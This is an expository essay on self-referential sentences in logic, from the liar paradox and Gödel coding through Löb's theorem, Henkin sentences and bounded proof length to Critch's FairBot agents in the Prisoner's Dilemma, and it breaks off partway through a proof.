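# Sentences that refer to their own processing: how a logic can allow them without paradox

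## How a sentence can refer to itself, and when that produces a contradiction

A sentence is self-referential if it refers to itself, as "This sentence is in English" does. The famous liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction whether one takes it to be true or not. Historians often credit it to Eubulides the Megarian, in the 4th century BC. Banning all self-reference would exclude the liar sentence, but it would also exclude many harmless sentences and some useful ones.

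Brody and Perlis, in *Diasynchronic Logic* (2022), sketch a logic for a reasoning agent that can have thoughts such as "This sentence has 5 words" and "This thought is taking too long". The first is true, as counting its words shows. The second may also be true, and an agent that noticed this mid-thought could stop and settle for a rougher answer. The problem is how a logic can allow such sentences without also allowing the liar's contradiction.

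Both of these sentences concern their own processing. The word covers four activities:

- production, which is writing or uttering the sentence, and which takes time and uses up words;
- proof, which is deriving the sentence from axioms;
- evaluation, which is working out whether the sentence is true or false;
- belief, which is a reasoner's coming to accept the sentence.

A sentence about the outcome of its own evaluation can lead to paradox, because that outcome depends on whether the sentence is true, and so the sentence's truth can end up depending on itself. A sentence about its own word count doesn't have this problem, because the number of words is the same whether or not the sentence is true.

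### Demonstratives, names and quotation

The usual way to make a sentence refer to itself is to use the demonstrative phrase "this sentence". Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, reports the objection that the phrase, used in this way, refers to nothing. If it did refer to a sentence, we should be able to replace it with a quotation of that sentence. Doing so with "This sentence is false" gives "'This sentence is false' is false", which attributes falsity to the quoted sentence rather than to itself. Repeating the replacement does not help, because the innermost quotation still contains the demonstrative.

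A sentence can also refer to itself by a proper name instead of a demonstrative. In *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, Kripke (2020) repeats an example from his 1975 paper, in which "Jack" names the sentence "Jack is short". He argues that this isn't circular, because the sentence doesn't need a meaning before we name it. We name an uninterpreted string of marks. We can name any object we like, and nobody would object to calling that string "Harry". Once we call it "Jack", the string becomes meaningful, and true. Kripke makes this claim only for sentences, and leaves open whether the propositions they express can refer to themselves in the same direct way.

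Quine's device produces self-reference without a demonstrative or a name. He takes the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" and writes it twice in a row, first inside quotation marks and then without them. The resulting sentence describes how to build a string of words, and the string built that way is the sentence itself. The sentence therefore attributes falsity to itself, and the objection to "this sentence" does not apply.

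That version is a liar sentence, but the same construction can also produce sentences without a contradiction. The phrase "contains eighteen words when appended to its own quotation" has nine words, so appending it to its own quotation gives a sentence of eighteen words, and the sentence is true.

### Gödel coding and the diagonal lemma

Arithmetic has no quotation marks, and its formulas are about numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way for them to refer to formulas, by giving every formula a number, its code. In a toy version, the symbols 0, S ("the successor of") and = have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. To code a string, raise the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on to the numbers of its symbols, and multiply. The formula 0=0 then has the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the formula from 270. Statements about formulas become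 statements about numbers, which arithmetic can express. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral of the code of A, and is used to refer to A as quotation marks would be.

A sentence still cannot simply contain the numeral of its own code, at least under this kind of coding. The numeral for n is 0 preceded by n copies of S, so it has n + 1 symbols. Any formula containing it therefore has more than n symbols, and its code is a product of more than n primes, which is greater than n.

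Quine's trick has an arithmetical counterpart that solves the problem. The substitution function takes two numbers, m and n. If m is the code of a formula with one gap, marked by the variable x, the function returns the code of the formula produced by filling the gap with the numeral for n. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, and arithmetic can express it. m and n can be the same number, in which case the function fills a formula's gap with the numeral for its own code, much as Quine appends a phrase to its own quotation.

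The diagonal lemma makes this general. Take Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, or any other theory that contains enough arithmetic. For every formula F(x) there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

The proof below follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*.

1. Let Sub(x, y, z) be the arithmetical formula for "z is the result of applying the substitution function to x and y".
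2. Given F(x), let B(x) be the formula ∃y [F(y) ∧ Sub(x, x, y)]. In words, the formula that results from putting x into the formula with code x has the property F.
3. Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k), with the numeral for k in the gap.
4. Putting k into the formula with code k gives D. The theory can prove this, and can prove that the result is unique, so it proves that Sub(k, k, y) holds exactly when y = ⌜D⌝.
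5. D is the sentence ∃y [F(y) ∧ Sub(k, k, y)]. By step 4 it is provably equivalent to ∃y [F(y) ∧ y = ⌜D⌝], and that is just F(⌜D⌝).

D and F(⌜D⌝) are different strings of symbols, and the lemma links them only by a provable equivalence. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) calls this indirect self-reference. Some logicians would avoid talking about self-reference altogether. The same paper cites Craig Smoryński's view that the notion of a sentence expressing something about itself "has not proven fruitful", and agrees as far as the formal theorems go, since Gödel's technical results never use that notion. But Gödel also gave an informal argument in the introduction to his paper, and judging it requires a working notion of what it is for a sentence to be about itself.

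Gödel may have been wary of anything more direct. He argued in a footnote that his sentence involved no faulty circularity, because it mentions a formula that only afterwards, "so to speak by chance", turns out to be the sentence itself. Kripke reads the footnote as suggesting that a direct construction might be faulty, and shows that it need not be. He lists all the formulas A₁(x), A₂(x), ... of the original language and, for each one, adds a new constant aᵢ and an axiom stating that aᵢ equals the code of Aᵢ(aᵢ). Each constant is then a "Jack", because it names the code of a sentence in which it occurs. The additions are safe, because replacing every new constant with the numeral it stands for turns any proof in the larger theory into a proof in the original one.

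Kripke's other method, which Raymond Smullyan found independently, changes the coding. If the smallest prime used is 3, every ordinary code is odd, which leaves the even numbers for formulas that contain the numeral of their own code. Kripke finds the added constants much more natural. With either method, self-reference alone does not make a consistent arithmetic inconsistent.

### A self-description with two solutions, one, or none

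A sentence can describe itself without mentioning truth. One example is "This sentence has N letters", where N stands for a number written in words. The other words have 4 + 8 + 3 + 7 = 22 letters, so the sentence is true exactly when the number is 22 more than the count of letters in its name.

| Number | Letters in its name | Number minus letters |
|---|---|---|
| thirty | 6 | 24 |
| thirty-one | 9 | 22 |
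| thirty-two | 9 | 23 |
| thirty-three | 11 | 22 |
| thirty-four | 10 | 24 |
| thirty-five | 10 | 25 |
| thirty-six | 9 | 27 |
| thirty-seven | 11 | 26 |
| thirty-eight | 11 | 27 |
| thirty-nine | 10 | 29 |
| forty | 5 | 35 |

Numbers below thirty give at most 19 in the last column and numbers above forty give at least 33, so the table includes every candidate. The value 22 appears twice, so "This sentence has thirty-one letters" and "This sentence has thirty-three letters" are both true.

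Changing the verb can change the number of solutions. In "This sentence consists of N letters", the fixed words have 29 letters. The table lists 29 only for thirty-nine, so that is the only solution. In "This sentence comprises N letters", the fixed words have 28 letters, which does not appear in the table, so no number makes the sentence true. Someone who kept correcting the number would end up alternating between two wrong answers, because the sentence has 39 letters with "thirty-eight" and 38 with "thirty-nine". This is not a paradox, because the sentence is false whichever number is used.

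(Sentences that list how often each letter of the alphabet occurs in them are far harder to find, because correcting one number word upsets several of the other counts. Lee Sallows recalls that in 1983 he was already thinking of a program to count the letters for him while he revised such a sentence on screen.)

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the usual argument that each assumption about L's truth leads to its opposite. If L is true, then things are as L describes them, so L is not true. If L is not true, then things are again as L describes them, so L is true.

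The liar sentence alternates between "true" and "not true" much as the search for a number to fit "comprises" went from 38 to 39 and back to 38. That search could fail without contradiction, because the number of letters is fixed before we ask whether the sentence is true, and a sentence that gives the wrong number is simply false. With the liar, the values we are trying are "true" and "not true" themselves, so when neither fits, we have no other value to assign.

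Four ingredients go into the argument:

- self-reference, by any of the devices above;
- negation, the "not" in "not true";
- a truth predicate T that applies to sentences of its own language and obeys schema T, by which T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A holds for every sentence A;
- classical logic.

Alfred Tarski turned the argument into a proof that any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains schema T for all its own sentences is inconsistent. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬T(x) gives a sentence λ for which the theory proves λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). Schema T gives λ ↔ T(⌜λ⌝), so the theory also proves T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, "even 1 + 1 = 3", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* puts it.

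The result is called Tarski's undefinability theorem because it also implies that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of codes of true arithmetic sentences. Any such formula would satisfy schema T. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not truth for its own sentences. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, therefore separates the language we talk about (the object language) from the language we use to talk about it (the metalanguage).

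Removing one ingredient is often enough to block the argument. Without negation, the liar becomes the truth-teller, "This sentence is true". The truth-teller is odd but not contradictory, because we can consistently call it either true or false. It therefore has two solutions, like the letter sentence with "has".

Quine, following Bertrand Russell and Tarski, weakens the truth predicate instead. He numbers every truth word (true₀, true₁ and so on) and allows each to apply only to expressions whose own truth words have lower numbers. "This sentence is not true₀" breaks this rule, so Quine counts it as meaningless. He calls every available way out, including this one, "desperate" and an artificial departure from established usage. He thinks the liar is one of the paradoxes that force people to give up a trusted pattern of reasoning, in this case the unrestricted use of "true".

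The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* points out that weakening the logic by giving up only the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence or its negation holds, does not prevent the contradiction. Without that law, the liar might be neither true nor untrue, but the contradiction can still be derived. If the liar is true, then it is not true, which is a contradiction. By reductio (rejecting a supposition that leads to a contradiction), it follows without any premises that the liar is not true. But that is what the liar states, so it is also true. This derivation does not use excluded middle. A logic that keeps the full truth predicate must therefore give up something else too, such as this form of reductio.

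The four ingredients are enough for a contradiction, but some paradoxes need fewer. Curry's paradox, for example, does not use negation. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose that it is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its if-clause, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Removing negation from a language therefore does not make an unrestricted truth predicate safe.

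Stephen Yablo's paradox seems to do without self-reference. It is an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence on the list were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But that would make the next sentence true, which is a contradiction, so none of the sentences is true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, which makes the first one true. Philosophers still dispute whether the list contains hidden self-reference. The paradox does need infinitely many sentences, because the list would be consistent if each sentence referred to only finitely many later ones.

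*Paradox with just self-reference* (Parent, 2016) goes further and derives a contradiction without any truth predicate. The derivation uses a specially defined term whose application to an expression depends on which name one uses for that expression. A colleague objected that this is merely a bad definition. The objection seems right, since a term that applies to an object under one name but not under another does not define a property of the object.

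Curry's and Yablo's paradoxes both still need a truth predicate that obeys schema T without restriction, or something close to it. "This sentence has 5 words" is safe because it needs no such predicate. So for any logic that admits sentences about their own processing, we should ask which of the four ingredients it lacks or weakens. Gödel's sentences refer to provability instead of truth, Kripke's theory of truth leaves some sentences without a truth value, and a sentence in Brody and Perlis's logic that reports its own length in timesteps is about a clock rather than truth.

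## "This sentence is provable" and "This sentence is not provable"

By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it can define provability. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a coding of formulas extends to a coding of proofs. An algorithm can check whether the number p codes a proof of the formula with code x, so an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) can express this relation. The provability predicate is ∃p Proof(p, x). Below, □A abbreviates this predicate applied to ⌜A⌝, so □A means that A is provable in PA.

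The diagonal lemma, applied to "is not provable", gives a sentence G for which PA proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

This is the liar sentence with "provable" in place of "true". The liar's contradiction relied on schema T. If PA proved the corresponding principle, □A → A, for every sentence A, it would prove □G → G. Since it also proves G → ¬□G, it would prove □G → ¬□G, and therefore ¬□G. By the equivalence, it would then prove G. But any actual proof of G has a code that passes the mechanical test, and PA can carry out the test, so PA would also prove □G, contradicting ¬□G.

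So if PA is consistent, it does not prove □A → A for every A, and the liar's argument cannot be completed in PA. Logicians call □A → A the reflection principle for A. Anyone who accepts PA's axioms as true will accept every instance of it. The obvious argument is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, but PA has no truth predicate with which to state this.

### Gödel's sentence

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that PA neither proves nor refutes G. The two halves need different assumptions. For the first half:

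1. Suppose PA proves G. As before, PA can check the proof, so it proves □G.
2. PA proves G → ¬□G, so it also proves ¬□G.
3. PA is therefore inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

For the second half:

1. Suppose PA proves ¬G. By the equivalence, it proves □G, which means that some number codes a proof of G.
2. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G as well, so no number codes such a proof. PA can check this for each number separately. It proves that 0 does not code a proof of G, that 1 does not, and so on.
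3. PA therefore proves that some number has a certain property, and also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property.

Step 3 is not yet a contradiction, because no finite collection of these theorems is contradictory. Gödel excluded this by assuming the theory is ω-consistent, which means it never proves such a combination. Kripke notes that 1-consistency is enough, a weaker assumption that applies the same requirement only to properties we can check mechanically.

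If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G states that PA does not prove it, G is true. G can be both true and unprovable in PA without contradiction, whereas the liar sentence would have to be both true and untrue.

### Henkin's question

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves the opposite sentence, "This sentence is provable", or leaves it undecided. Formally, this is a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), suggest why Henkin did not list "refutable" as a third option. If PA refuted H, it would prove that H has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel had already shown it can't do.

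H, the sentence "This sentence is provable", looks like the truth-teller. If H is provable, then it is true, as a theorem should be. If H is not provable, then it is false, and a theory whose theorems are all true does not prove it. Both answers are coherent, and it is hard to see what could favour one over the other.

Martin Löb found the answer in 1955. He used conditions on the provability predicate that simplify an earlier list by Hilbert and Bernays:

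- **D1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **D2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** PA proves □A → □□A.

We have already used D1. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding the line B gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 proved inside PA, and it takes the most work to verify.

Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. In the following proof, PA proves every numbered line.

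1. □A → A. This is the assumption.
2. λ ↔ (□λ → A). The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence λ.
3. □(λ → (□λ → A)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □λ → □(□λ → A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □λ → (□□λ → □A), from line 4 by D2.
6. □λ → □□λ, by D3.
7. □λ → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □λ → A, from lines 7 and 1.
9. λ, from lines 8 and 2.
10. □λ, from line 9 by D1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

The sentence λ is "If this sentence is provable, then A", which is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Curry's argument proves A even when A is "Santa Claus exists". Löb's argument does not, and the difference is at line 8. With an unrestricted truth predicate, A follows directly from the truth of Curry's sentence. The provability of λ implies only that A is provable (line 7), and deriving A from that requires reflection for A (line 1), which PA may not prove.

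Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. Henkin's sentence is therefore provable and true, and the other answer that looked coherent, that it is unprovable and false, is wrong.

No similar argument settles whether the truth-teller is true. Schema T gives T(⌜A⌝) → A for every sentence A, true or false, so we learn nothing about the truth-teller from having this conditional for it. By contrast, □A → A is provable only when A is a theorem, so a sentence constructed to make □A → A provable must be a theorem.

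(Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The journal's referee suggested the general theorem, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.)

### Consistency

The second incompleteness theorem follows when A is the false sentence 0=1. Reflection for A is then □(0=1) → 0=1, which is equivalent to ¬□(0=1) because PA refutes 0=1. This sentence states that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything and a consistent one does not prove 0=1. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence, then PA proves 0=1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

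Gödel's original argument did not need Löb's theorem. As Detlefsen (1998) describes it in *Gödel's theorems*, the argument proves inside the theory that if the theory is consistent, then G. So the theory can't prove its own consistency, or it would also prove G. The derivability conditions make this proof short. PA proves □G → □¬□G by D1 and D2, and □G → □□G by D3, so it proves □G → □(0=1). Therefore, if PA is consistent, G has no proof, which is G. Conversely, an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including G. So G is provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

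The theorem is about proofs in PA itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem does not rule out a conclusive argument for a theory's consistency by other means, and that many theories have such an argument.

If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it gives a consistent theory, U. U proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0=1, but it also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof. So U is not ω-consistent.

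U shows a gap in the usual argument that a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability must be true if it is unprovable. U proves that U is inconsistent, so it refutes "0=1 is not provable in U". It also refutes 0=1, so it proves that the two are equivalent. Although 0=1 is unprovable in U, it is false. The argument therefore requires the equivalence to be true, not only provable. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* repairs the argument in two ways. One adds an assumption about the soundness of the theory or the complexity of the formulas, and the other uses direct self-reference. The argument still works for PA's own sentence G, because the equivalence rests on elementary calculations with codes.

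### Solutions without self-reference

G turned out to be equivalent to "0=1 is not provable", which does not refer to itself. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, generalizes this result. It covers any self-description built from provability and propositional connectives in which the sentence mentions itself only inside "is provable". Every such description has a solution without self-reference, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* concludes that self-reference "is not really necessary".

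| Self-description | Solution without self-reference | Status, if PA's theorems are all true |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not provable" | 0=1 is not provable | True, not provable |
| "I am provable" | 0=0 | True, provable |
| "My negation is provable" | 0=1 is provable | False, but PA does not refute it |
| "If I am provable, then A" | If A is provable, then A | True, provable only if A is |

When a sentence can mention itself only inside "is provable", exactly one sentence satisfies its defining condition, up to provable equivalence. Without that restriction, there can be many solutions or none. Under schema T, the truth-teller amounts to the condition p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies, and the liar amounts to p ↔ ¬p, which no sentence satisfies.

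### Does the answer depend on how we write "provable"?

In 1953, before Löb, Georg Kreisel answered that Henkin's question depends on how provability is expressed. He proposed that a formula expresses provability if, for each number n, PA proves that formula applied to n exactly when PA proves the formula with code n. By that standard, some sentences that attribute provability to themselves are refutable.

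The simplest example is due to Henkin himself. It needs a language with enough function symbols to build terms for codes. Let P(x) be the usual provability predicate. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a term t whose value is the code of the sentence

t ≠ t ∧ P(t).

Now define a predicate K(x) as x ≠ t ∧ P(x). Substituting t for x gives K(t), which is the sentence displayed above. So t names K(t), and K(t) attributes K to itself. K(t) is also refutable by pure logic, since t = t.

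K nevertheless meets Kreisel's standard. For every sentence other than K(t), the clause x ≠ t is true and PA can prove it, so K agrees with P. PA refutes K(t) itself and so, if consistent, does not prove it. K therefore applies to exactly the theorems of PA. Changing the definition to x = t ∨ P(x) produces a sentence that is provable for an equally trivial reason.

In a review the following year, Henkin objected that such a formula expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even though both are true of the same sentences. We can check his complaint using the derivability conditions. PA proves the conditional 0=1 → K(t), because anything follows from a falsehood, so it proves that K applies to that conditional. If K obeyed D2, PA would prove that if K applies to 0=1, then K applies to K(t). But PA refutes the claim that K applies to K(t), so it would prove that K does not apply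 to 0=1. Since K agrees with P on 0=1, PA would have proved its own consistency. K therefore violates D2, and Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

Löb's conditions do not define provability. Halbach and Visser point out that the predicate x = x satisfies them all, and nobody thinks it expresses provability. But Löb's result, that every Henkin sentence is provable, requires only that all genuine provability predicates meet his conditions. Kreisel instead needed every predicate that meets his standard to be genuine, and K is a good reason to doubt that.

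### Does a diagonal sentence refer to itself?

Craig Smoryński was the first to notice a second peculiarity in the example. The predicate K already contains the term t, so K(t) was not obtained by applying the diagonal lemma to K. Applying the standard construction to K gives a different term s and a sentence K(s). PA proves s ≠ t, so K(s) is equivalent to P(s). This makes K(s) an ordinary Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem. K(s) and K(t) both attribute K to themselves, yet PA proves K(s) and refutes K(t).

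Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* (2014), conclude that such results can depend on the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the way of obtaining the self-referential sentence. This raises the question of when a sentence attributes a property to itself. It isn't enough for PA to prove that the sentence is equivalent to the statement that it has the property. For example, PA proves both 0=0 and □(0=0), so it proves that they are equivalent, but 0=0 is about zero, not about its own provability.

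A stricter test requires the sentence to contain a term for itself. It must have the form F(t), where the value of t is the code of F(t). K(t) still passes this test, and an example from Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, shows the problem. Let (A) be the sentence "(A) = (A)" and (B) the sentence "(B) = (A)". (B) plainly attributes to itself the property of being identical with (A). We can read (A) in the same way, or as attributing to itself the property of being identical with itself. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, show that if the gap occurs n times in a formula, the resulting sentence passes the test for up to 2ⁿ − 1 different properties.

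As a remedy, they require a uniform construction, which builds the term from any formula by the same basic operations, such as substitution and naming. Gödel's method is uniform in this sense. Uniformity alone still allows refutable Henkin sentences if the coding is contrived enough, so they also require that the relation between names and the things named not be circular. Together, the two requirements exclude a predicate that already contains its own term, as K does. They then construct another refutable Henkin sentence that meets both requirements, and need a stronger condition on naming to exclude it.

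Kripke's direct self-reference is hard to place in this programme. Grabmayr and colleagues call it a delicate question whether all codings with built-in self-reference, like his, produce only accidental cases. Grabmayr and Visser report in *Self-reference upfront* (2023) that Richard Heck, by contrast, regards sentences that contain a term for themselves as the only legitimate way to formalise truly self-referential reasoning in arithmetic.

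Kripke proves the incompleteness theorem again using his added constants. One of them, a, names the code of the sentence "a is unprovable in the extended system". That sentence is unprovable if the system is consistent, and irrefutable if the system is 1-consistent. Since the constants are a safe addition, the result also holds for the original theory. Anyone who thinks the diagonal lemma gives only an equivalence, rather than real self-reference, can use this version.

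The dispute matters even less for Henkin's sentence, provided that the predicate satisfies D1 to D3. Löb's theorem then shows that any sentence PA proves equivalent to its own provability is provable, whether or not it is really about itself. Without those conditions, even a sentence built by the standard construction may not be provable. Halbach reports that the construction gives a refutable sentence for a predicate of Visser's that meets Kreisel's standard, and an undecidable sentence for one of Lavinia Picollo's.

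The objection has force for the truth-teller. Arithmetic can define truth for limited classes of its sentences, such as the Σ₁ sentences, which in effect state that some number passes a mechanical test. A truth-teller for Σ₁ truth is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and we can ask whether PA proves it. But every Σ₁ sentence, including 0=0 and 0=1, is equivalent to the statement that it is Σ₁-true, so no theorem about all such sentences can settle whether the truth-teller is provable. According to Halbach, the natural version of this truth-teller is refutable, given a coding in which longer expressions get larger codes. However, Vann McGee observed that provability in a certain weak fragment of PA also works as a truth predicate for Σ₁ sentences. The truth-teller that uses McGee's predicate is a Henkin sentence for the fragment, so it is provable by Löb's theorem.

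### What a reasoner cannot prove about its own proofs

Suppose a reasoner accepts exactly the theorems of PA, or of some stronger theory whose provability predicate obeys D1 to D3. It might want to establish that whatever it proves is true. It can express this claim one sentence at a time, as □A → A for each sentence A. But if it proves □A → A for every A, then by Löb's theorem it proves every A, including 0=1.

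A reasoner can prove "If I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can prove X anyway. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. A reasoner that proves "If I can prove the Riemann Hypothesis, then it is true" also proves the hypothesis, even though a careful reasoner could seemingly assert that conditional without taking a position on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the reasoner has proved a falsehood.

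The reasoner could instead adopt every instance of □A → A as a new axiom, with □ still meaning provability in PA. If PA's theorems are true, so are the new axioms, and the stronger theory proves that PA is consistent. But □ does not cover proofs that use the new axioms. If the reasoner replaces □ with a predicate that does, Löb's theorem applies to that predicate too.

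## "This sentence has no short proof"

Gödel's sentence G has no proof in PA of any length. For a reasoner with limited time, the length of a proof matters as well as its existence, and Rohit Parikh found a relative of G that mentions length. Choose a number n and apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "has no proof shorter than n symbols". This gives a sentence C for which PA proves

C ↔ C has no proof shorter than n symbols.

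If PA is consistent, C is true and PA proves it, but only by a long proof. Surprisingly, PA also has a short proof that C is provable. The arguments below follow Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, which takes the result from Parikh's *Existence and Feasibility in Arithmetic*.

This section needs shorter numerals. So far the numeral for n has been 0 preceded by n copies of S. Any proof of C contains C, which contains the numeral for n, so with those numerals every proof of C would trivially have more than n symbols. Logicians who study proof length therefore write numbers in binary, where the numeral for a million has only 20 digits.

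### A long proof, and a short proof that it exists

Suppose C is false. Then C has a proof shorter than n symbols. PA can check this proof, so it proves that C has such a proof, and by the equivalence it proves ¬C. Since PA also proves C, it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, C is true.

PA cannot prove G by checking possible proofs one at a time, because there are infinitely many. But only finitely many strings are shorter than n symbols, and PA can prove of each one that it is not a proof of C. PA can therefore prove that C has no proof shorter than n symbols, which is C itself. This is not a contradiction, because the resulting proof is far longer than n symbols. If n is 1,001 and the alphabet has 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, to rule out of length 1,000 alone.

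The proof that C is provable is much shorter:

1. If C has no proof at all, then it has no proof shorter than n, so C is true.
2. If C is true, then checking all the shorter strings produces a proof of C.
3. So if C has no proof, it has a proof.
4. Therefore C has a proof.

PA can carry out this argument. The argument's length hardly depends on n, because step 2 describes the search through the shorter strings without performing it. The number n appears only as a numeral, which has just 333 binary digits even for n = 10¹⁰⁰.

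PA has a short proof that C is provable, but this does not give a short proof of C. Getting from □C to C requires the reflection principle □C → C. PA proves this principle, because it proves C, but has no short proof of it. Suppose that n is a million and that the proof of □C takes 5,000 symbols. If □C → C had a proof of 900,000 symbols, we could join the two proofs, add the line C, and have a proof of C in fewer than a million symbols. But C has no proof that short. Nearly all the length of a proof of C by this route therefore comes from proving □C → C.

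A mathematician who trusts PA will accept C after reading the short proof of □C. That trust is an extra assumption. The argument that C is true if PA is consistent takes only a few lines and can be carried out in PA, so C has a short proof if we add the axiom "PA is consistent".

### How long does it take to rule out a short contradiction?

Let Con(m) be the sentence "No proof in PA of at most m symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's second theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove this for all m at once. But it proves Con(m) for each particular m, since that needs only a finite check. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked how long these proofs have to be.

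*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) reviews what is known about the length of proofs of Con(m). Friedman showed that a proof needs at least m^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. He also asked whether Con(m) has proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of m, and it does.

The lower bound comes from adapting Gödel's argument to bounded lengths, with a sentence like Parikh's in place of G:

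1. If C had a proof shorter than n symbols, PA could check it and derive a contradiction. The check takes at most about nᵈ symbols, for some fixed d, and so does the whole contradiction.
2. PA can carry out step 1 in general terms, so it has a short proof of "If Con(nᵈ), then C".
3. If Con(nᵈ) had a proof much shorter than n symbols, C would have a proof shorter than n, which it does not.
4. So for m = nᵈ, a proof of Con(m) needs roughly n symbols or more, and n is m to the power 1/d.

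For the upper bound, PA can use its definitions of truth for formulas of limited complexity, which get longer as the limit rises. A proof of at most m symbols contains only formulas of at most m symbols, so PA can prove that every line of such a proof is true and therefore that no such proof ends in 0=1. Since C follows from Con(nᵈ), C also has a proof whose length is at most some fixed power of n, which is much shorter than a proof that checks 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings.

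A reasoner can thus prove that its own proofs of up to m symbols are free of contradiction, but the proof of this gets longer as m grows. For proof systems with a rule that lets one name an object and then reason about it, Pudlák gives a better lower bound on that length, proportional to m/(log m)². Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 600 million symbols for m = 10¹², although the numeral for m has only 40 binary digits. If PA had a single proof that no contradiction of any length exists, inserting the numeral for m would prove Con(m) with only about log m extra symbols. For large m, the resulting proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows, so PA has no such single proof, which is Gödel's second theorem.

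These bounds concern a theory's proofs about itself. Pudlák conjectures that a sufficiently weaker theory needs longer proofs to rule out short contradictions in a stronger one, and that no fixed power of m bounds their length. Proving this would be extremely difficult because it would imply that P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in computer science.

### FairBot

An agent cannot use a proof that it cannot find within its budget. Critch studies agents with such a limit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both defect.

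The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither could gain by switching to another program. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

Critch's FairBot looks at what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written. Given a budget k, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If everything provable is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates once k is large enough to fit the proof, which is very short.

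When FairBot plays a copy of itself, it seems that each copy must wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, so that both searches run out and both copies defect. Critch got the answer wrong himself, and he reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first.

Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof, so p(k) is equivalent to □k p(k), where □k means that a proof of at most k symbols exists. This is Henkin's sentence with a limit on proof length, and Critch settles it with a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

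### Löb's theorem with a budget

FairBot needs this form of the bounded theorem: if PA proves that, for every k, □k p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold such that PA proves p(k) for every k above it.

The proof uses a second, smaller limit on proof length, g(k), which must grow faster than log k but slowly enough that checking a proof of g(k) symbols takes far fewer than k symbols. The choice g(k) = (log k)² works if the number of symbols needed to check a proof is at most a fixed power of the proof's length.

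1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose that ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the conditional in step 1.
3. Checking the supposed proof gives a proof of the conditional's if-clause.
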